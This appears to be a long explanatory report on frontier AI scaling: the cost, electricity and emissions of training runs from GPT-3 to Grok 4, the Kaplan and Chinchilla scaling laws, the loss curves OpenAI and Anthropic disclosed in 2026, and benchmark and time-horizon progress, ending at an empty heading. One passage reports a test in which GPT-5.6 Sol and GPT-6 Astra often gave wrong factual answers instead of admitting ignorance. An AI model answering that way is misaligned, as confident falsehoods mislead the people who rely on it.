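Buying chips costs much more than using them for one training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculate the cost of a run as the value the hardware loses during it plus the cost of electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. By this method, GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

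Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 was $4 million, and that the whole development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. That would put the final run at $1 million to $3.3 million, so Grok 4 cost about 150 to 490 times as much to train as GPT-3. It used 1,600 times as much compute, so each dollar bought 3 to 11 times as much compute.

Training costs have grown faster in recent years. Cottier and colleagues found that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 works out at 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI now puts the general trend at 3.5-fold a year and says that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the 5-fold Epoch AI reports.

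These figures for training runs exclude salaries. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff's pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of total development costs. The GPT-3 paper listed 25 contributors, and the GPT-4 report listed 284.

Electricity use has grown less than compute:

| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 |
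| Electricity | 1,287 megawatt-hours | 310,000 megawatt-hours | 240 |
| Emissions, by Patterson and colleagues and Epoch AI | 552 tonnes | 154,000 tonnes | 280 |
| Emissions, by Stanford HAI | 588 tonnes | 72,816 tonnes | 124 |

Training GPT-3 took as much electricity as about 120 average American households use in a year, and training Grok 4 took as much as about 29,000. The average household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

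Grok 4's training did 6.6 times as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as GPT-3's. Most of this gain depends on Grok 4's utilisation, the share of its hardware's peak speed that training achieved, which is uncertain. At peak speed, Grok 4's hardware does only a little more than twice as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as GPT-3's.

Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. GPT-3's chips and their cooling drew about 3.6 megawatts, so annual doubling gives about 126 megawatts by July 2025. This nearly matches the average of 128 megawatts that, on Epoch AI's assumptions, 100,000 H100s draw during training, including the other equipment and the cooling.

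For emissions, the two figures for GPT-3 nearly agree, but those for Grok 4 differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI counts all the electricity, including cooling and other equipment, and assumes it came from natural gas at 0.49 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Stanford HAI's figure for Grok 4 is 1.23 times its figure for Grok 3, which is also the ratio between the two models' estimated chip-hours, so the disagreement is probably about the power per chip or the emissions per kilowatt-hour. Chips drawing 700 watts each, at about the American average emissions rate, would produce Stanford HAI's total, so its estimate may leave out cooling and other equipment.

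Emissions also depend on where and how a developer trains a model. Stanford HAI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 emitted 597 tonnes, almost the same as training GPT-3, though DeepSeek-V3 took ten times as much compute. xAI powered Colossus largely with on-site gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed the turbines. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 also used 754 million litres of water for cooling and generating electricity.

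### Compute outside the final run

Before the final run, developers train smaller models to test ideas, and some of their attempts fail. They also train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went into final training runs:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
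| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI's spending figure is less reliable because Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

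Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax also benefited from compute that Anthropic had paid for. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

If experiments now take up a larger share of compute than in 2020, comparing only final training runs understates how much development compute has grown. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing models such as GPT-3 took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on final runs. If xAI divided its spending the same way, and a dollar bought as much compute for experiments as for final runs, developing Grok 4 took roughly 4,000 to 14,000 times as much compute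 as developing GPT-3.

This range is only a rough guide. OpenAI's total covers all its research, including work unrelated to any particular model. Denain and Wu also point out that chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments, because they sit idle between runs and while researchers look for errors.

A new model's training compute does not include the compute used to generate its synthetic training data either. A dense model with 72 billion parameters would perform about 7 × 10²³ operations to write 5 trillion tokens, more than twice the total for training GPT-3. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, the smaller model's training compute also excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

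Training compute also excludes inference, the work of answering users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to the reports Epoch AI used. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown much faster than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A training run on 100,000 H100s would have used nearly all of its capacity at the end of 2023, but only 6% at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the record for training compute has grown slowly since Grok 4. OpenAI could have used far more of its capacity for a single run, but it also needed chips for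 experiments and for its users.

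## What scaling laws predict for an increase of this size

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its parameters, training data or compute. Researchers find one by training many fairly small models and fitting a curve to the results. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the loss as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

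The best-known scaling law predicts that a thousandfold increase in compute from GPT-3 would reduce loss from about 2.00 to about 1.79. Another tenfold increase would reduce it only to 1.77. Researchers disagree about how much such reductions matter.

### Two answers to how models should grow

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of parameters, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Multiplying one of these quantities by a given factor therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage each time, as long as the other quantities don't limit performance. A hundredfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 30%, a hundredfold increase in data cuts it by 35%, and a thousandfold increase in compute cuts it by 29%. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase.

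The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. For the next two years, most developers made their models larger but kept the amount of training data about the same. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3.

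Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and training tokens should grow by about the same factor as each other when compute increases. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each to find the size with the lowest loss. Models that were too small could not learn enough, and models that were too large used up the compute before they had trained on enough tokens. The best size and the best number of tokens each grew roughly with the square root of compute. Two other analyses gave similar results.

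Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which skewed their advice. Many of their 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

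To test their result, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every test and takes much less compute to run.

By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. A developer scaling up from GPT-3 should therefore put most of the extra compute into data. With 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the best choice would be about 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or 9 times GPT-3's parameters and 110 times its data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of parameters and training tokens, but it took only about 31 times GPT-3's compute to train because it is a mixture of experts.

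### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the loss of a perfect predictor. No model can be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" will continue, so the loss never reaches zero. The fitted value is 1.69.
- **A/N^α** is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
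- **B/D^β** is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-3, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(175 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 billion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00.

The two penalties add up to 0.31. This is the reducible loss, the part that a larger model and more data could remove. Four fifths of it comes from the shortage of data.

| Change from GPT-3 | Compute | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
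|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 100 times the parameters | 100 | 0.013 | 0.251 | 1.95 |
| 100 times the tokens | 100 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 1.82 |
| 10 times the parameters, 100 times the tokens | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.069 | 1.79 |
| 100 times both | 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.069 | 1.77 |

A hundredfold increase in data lowers loss far more than a hundredfold increase in parameters. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94.

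The last tenfold increase in parameters, from 1.75 trillion to 17.5 trillion, takes ten times as much compute and lowers the loss by 0.015. A loss of 1.79 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 16.7%, and a loss of 1.77 raises this to 17.0%. If the largest models of 2025 had grown a hundredfold in parameters, as is commonly claimed, the formula suggests that most of that growth would have lowered the loss very little.

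These losses are predictions for DeepMind's mixture of texts and its tokeniser, not measurements of GPT-3 or its successors. They also extrapolate far beyond the experiments used to fit the formula. A model with 17.5 trillion parameters would be about 1,000 times as large as the largest in those experiments, and 30 trillion tokens is 60 times as much data. The formula also assumes that no training text is repeated, and repetition is hard to avoid at 30 trillion tokens.

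### The corrected constants

The published constants contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed many of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched these points poorly. The DeepMind paper also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

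The published constants also conflict with Chinchilla's own design. For 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, they give an optimum of about 550 billion parameters and 95 trillion tokens, or 170 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) give 1.8 trillion parameters and 29 trillion tokens, close to the results of the DeepMind team's other analyses.

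| Change from GPT-3 | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| 100 times the parameters | 0.012 | 0.132 | 1.96 |
| 100 times the tokens | 0.059 | 0.025 | 1.90 |
| 10 times the parameters, 100 times the tokens | 0.027 | 0.025 | 1.87 |
| 100 times both | 0.012 | 0.025 | 1.85 |

The corrected formula predicts a smaller fall in loss for the thousandfold increase, 0.14 instead of 0.22. The last tenfold increase in parameters again lowers the loss by 0.015. Using that compute to train on 300 trillion tokens instead would lower it by about 0.014, and the best split between parameters and data would lower it by only 0.017. The gain is small however the compute is used because, according to the formula, not much reducible loss remains by that point.

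How much further the loss can fall is uncertain, however. After the thousandfold increase, the model's loss is 0.10 above the floor by the published constants and 0.05 above it by the corrected ones. The two fits' estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, although both use data from the same experiments.

### Mixtures of experts

The Chinchilla formula describes dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would overestimate performance if given the total parameter count and underestimate it if given only the active parameters.

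A 2022 study suggested that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades as they grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that it kept the number of training tokens fixed and so may have underestimated the benefit. Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure the advantage again in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Their scaling law predicts how many times more compute a dense model would need to match a given mixture of experts. This multiple grows with the compute budget and as a power of sparsity, which means it is larger when a smaller share of the experts is in use. Dividing the network into smaller experts raises the multiple up to a point and then lowers it.

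To check the law, the Ant Group team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed equally well, though the mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute.

Moonshot fitted a similar law when it designed Kimi K2, which uses 8 of its 384 experts per token, or one in 48. A model that used one in 8 would need 1.69 times the compute to reach the same loss, and one that used one in 32 would need 1.15 times. The gains from sparsity are shrinking at this level, and a sparser model is harder to run across many chips.

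If Kimi K2 has the same sevenfold advantage as Ant Group's model, its 32 billion active parameters are equivalent to about 230 billion in a dense model. For a dense model of that size trained on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.90. It predicts the same loss for GPT-3 trained on 100 times its original number of tokens, which would take more than ten times Kimi K2's compute. This calculation is rough because Kimi K2 is much larger than the models used to fit either law. Still, it suggests that Moonshot got a large part of the predicted benefit of a thousandfold increase with less than ten times GPT-3's compute.

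### What a small fall in loss is worth

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws that inspired developers to spend so much on compute show very poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The returns are logarithmic at best, so a developer has to multiply the compute each time to keep reducing the loss by the same amount. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reductions even get smaller. Each tenfold increase in compute, split optimally between model size and training data, removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute.

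Others argue that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, attributes this view to the team behind GPT-4.5. The team sees prediction as a form of compression, because a model has to find more of the structure behind new text to predict it better.

A small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in ability, because many tokens are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and even a weak model predicts them well. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on following an argument or getting a sum right, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer there from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.04, though the model has gone from nearly useless to fairly good at following arguments and doing sums.

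Test scores give some direct evidence of how much a fall in loss improves a model. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, 16 points below Gopher, though the formula puts their losses within 0.01 of each other. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different texts and with different methods than DeepMind used for Gopher, and the formula accounts only for the size of the model and the amount of text. Comparing models from different developers is therefore little help in judging the effect of a given fall in loss.

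Test scores can also follow a regular curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a power law in the training budget, if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Under such a law, a model's accuracy might rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, then 92%, each time for the same multiple of compute. The scores improve a great deal while the loss changes little, but each step still takes many times more compute than the one before.

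Ord's argument about cost therefore holds up, but it doesn't establish how much the gains are worth. Going from 84% to 92% accuracy halves the number of errors, which could turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that people can leave to work alone.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could not check these predictions against the leading models, because developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is the best guide to the pace of progress, because most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. OpenAI calculated the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed set of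 its own code that it had kept out of their training.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives several of the figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also lists the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
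| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | not known |

These losses are not comparable with the Chinchilla figures, since code is easier to predict than ordinary text.

Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). METR gives a range of about four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet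 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

A scaling law would not predict this. Even if compute grew by a steady factor each year, the loss should fall more and more slowly, and the record for training compute has grown more slowly since mid-2025. Loss fell by 13% from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take about 17 times the compute with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is only about 3.6 times GPT-4.5's, which would account for roughly half of the fall. However, the exponent comes from web text, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have taken more compute than GPT-6 Astra. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published its compute.

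One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applying two years of accumulated research at once and using computing capacity it already had. If so, the sevenfold figure comes from comparing a recovery with a stall, and it would be a mistake to expect the new rate to last. The explanation fits OpenAI's history, since the company probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

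The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI changing tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at predicting other text.

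Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, shows a milder acceleration. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a rate of about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview (April 2026) to 0.225 for an unreleased model that November, a rate of about 0.043 a year. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

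Loss has fallen faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem, and that better use can raise test scores when loss barely changes. Epoch AI found that progress in ability had sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time.

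Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, announced the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 is far more capable. o3 also beats GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan regards loss as a lower bound on a model's ability, not an upper bound.

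Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than 320 times GPT-3's compute. McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so Epoch AI's speculative figure of 480 times GPT-3's compute for the older Claude Opus 4 may well be too high.

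These disclosures make Anthropic the clearer example of better methods substituting for scale. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, its best released model, loss fell by 15%. With the 2020 exponent, a drop that large would require 26 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if Fable 5.2 is one of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP, it used at most three times as much compute. Better data, model designs and training methods would have to account for most of the drop, since a scaling law holds all of these fixed.

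Kaplan now expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. 机器之心 reports that the developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

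## What the models of 2020, 2025 and 2026 can do

GPT-3 answered 44% of the questions on a broad test of academic knowledge, solved 5% of a set of school competition problems and wrote no working program on a basic coding test. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% or more on all three. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, solves nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark.

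Few benchmarks cover the whole period, because developers stop using them once the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

| Measure | GPT-3 (2020) | A leading model of 2025 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 43.9% | 93% (o3) | not reported |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | not reported | 86% (GPT-5) | 96.0% |
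| MATH (school competitions) | 5% | 98% (o3) | not reported |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (research mathematics) | not tested | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 97.6% (revised version) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 88% (o3) | not reported |
| METR's time horizon | about 9 seconds | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | about a working week |

### Knowledge and mathematics

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. Guessing gives 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists answering in their own fields would score about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023 and o3 reached 93% in 2025. Scores have little room left to rise because some of the questions contain errors. Researchers who rechecked a sample in 2024 estimated the share at about 6%.

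OpenAI left MMLU out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra and instead reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. That test is now saturated too. Astra scored 96.0%, and the five other models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers, but it got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. It could solve very few of the problems in MATH, a collection of 12,500 from American high-school competitions. Five years later, o3 solved 98% of a selection of 500 MATH problems.

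Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to stay difficult for longer. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it with answers that a program can check, and the Tier 4 problems are research-level. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, no model solved more than 2%. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the main set, and its smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, solved 19% and 8%. That October, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4. Less than a year later, Astra solved 97.6% of a revised Tier 4.

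Astra has also contributed to research, which a model that can solve set problems may still be unable to do. For more than ten years, the best proven result on close pairs of primes was that infinitely many are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra then helped to lower it to 186.

### Software and the length of tasks

HumanEval consists of 164 short programming exercises, each with tests that the program must pass. OpenAI found in 2021 that GPT-3 solved none of the exercises, and o3 later solved 88%. Current coding benchmarks use longer tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. Astra completes 57.9% of them, and no model yet scores close to the maximum.

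A percentage on one of these tests says little about how large a job a model can take on. METR's time horizon measures this in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
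2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the probability is one half.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among three-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

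| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
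| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The GPT-2 figure comes from the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, and the GPT-3 figure comes from METR's first set of estimates. The Opus 4.6 estimate is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For Astra, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information.

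The horizon became about 1,400 times as long from GPT-3 to GPT-5, and its growth has sped up. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the horizon grew about elevenfold in 13 months, or a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the one for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

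A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easier range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period may exaggerate the improvement. Growth since then has been above 30 minutes.

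Time horizons have become harder to measure as they have lengthened. In February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and it considers any result above 16 hours on that set unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Astra's figure of a working week comes from this update, so it isn't based on quite the same tasks as the figures for 2025.

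### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem of saturation by linking tests that overlap in time. If some models were given both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can also compare models that were given only one of them. Epoch AI gives each model a single number for general capability and each test an S-shaped curve that converts this number into an expected score. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

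A single test stops being useful as models improve because its curve flattens near 100%. Suppose a model at 140 on the index gets half the questions on some test right and a model at 150 gets 90%. On the same curve, a model at 160 would get about 99%. The first ten-point gain on the index adds 40 percentage points to the test score, and the second adds only about nine.

| Model | Released | ECI |
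|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without written reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the split is not exact, but the difference in slope is too large for a few misplaced models to explain.

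GPT-3 has no score in this series, which starts in 2023, but its MMLU result allows a rough estimate. GPT-3 scored 44% on that test, between two of Meta's first LLaMA models, which were tested in 2023. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 35% and the one with 13 billion scored 47%. Their index values are 96 and 100, which would put GPT-3 a little below 100, about 50 points behind GPT-5. More than half of that gap had closed by the time of GPT-4. The estimate could easily be ten points off, since it relies on one test and the index is imprecise for such weak models.

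One company's models can improve faster than the frontier as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, on the company's internal version of the index. The published report leaves out most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic's best score also rose faster in Epoch AI's public data, from about 13 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025 to about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Part of this was catching up, since Anthropic's best model was about five points behind OpenAI's in August 2025, so the overall record could still have risen at a steady 14 points a year.

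### GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. Its own results, which take each model's best score at any effort setting, support this on some tests but not on others:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (revised) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% | – |
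| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | 63.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | 66 | 63 | 59 |

Astra's largest lead was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, though OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings that it says better match real use.

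The last row of the table comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no overall gain from Sol to Astra on the company's index of many tests and placed Astra five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also led on the company's index of coding agents, by 70 to 67. Astra improved in some areas and got worse in others, including customer support and reasoning over long documents.

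Artificial Analysis also measured what models do when they don't know the answer to a factual question. Sol gave a wrong answer 92% of the time instead of admitting it didn't know, and Astra did so 51% of the time. That is a large improvement in one release, but 51% is still high for a model that can do research mathematics.

Both companies have since released successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These now have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

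### What people predicted in 2020

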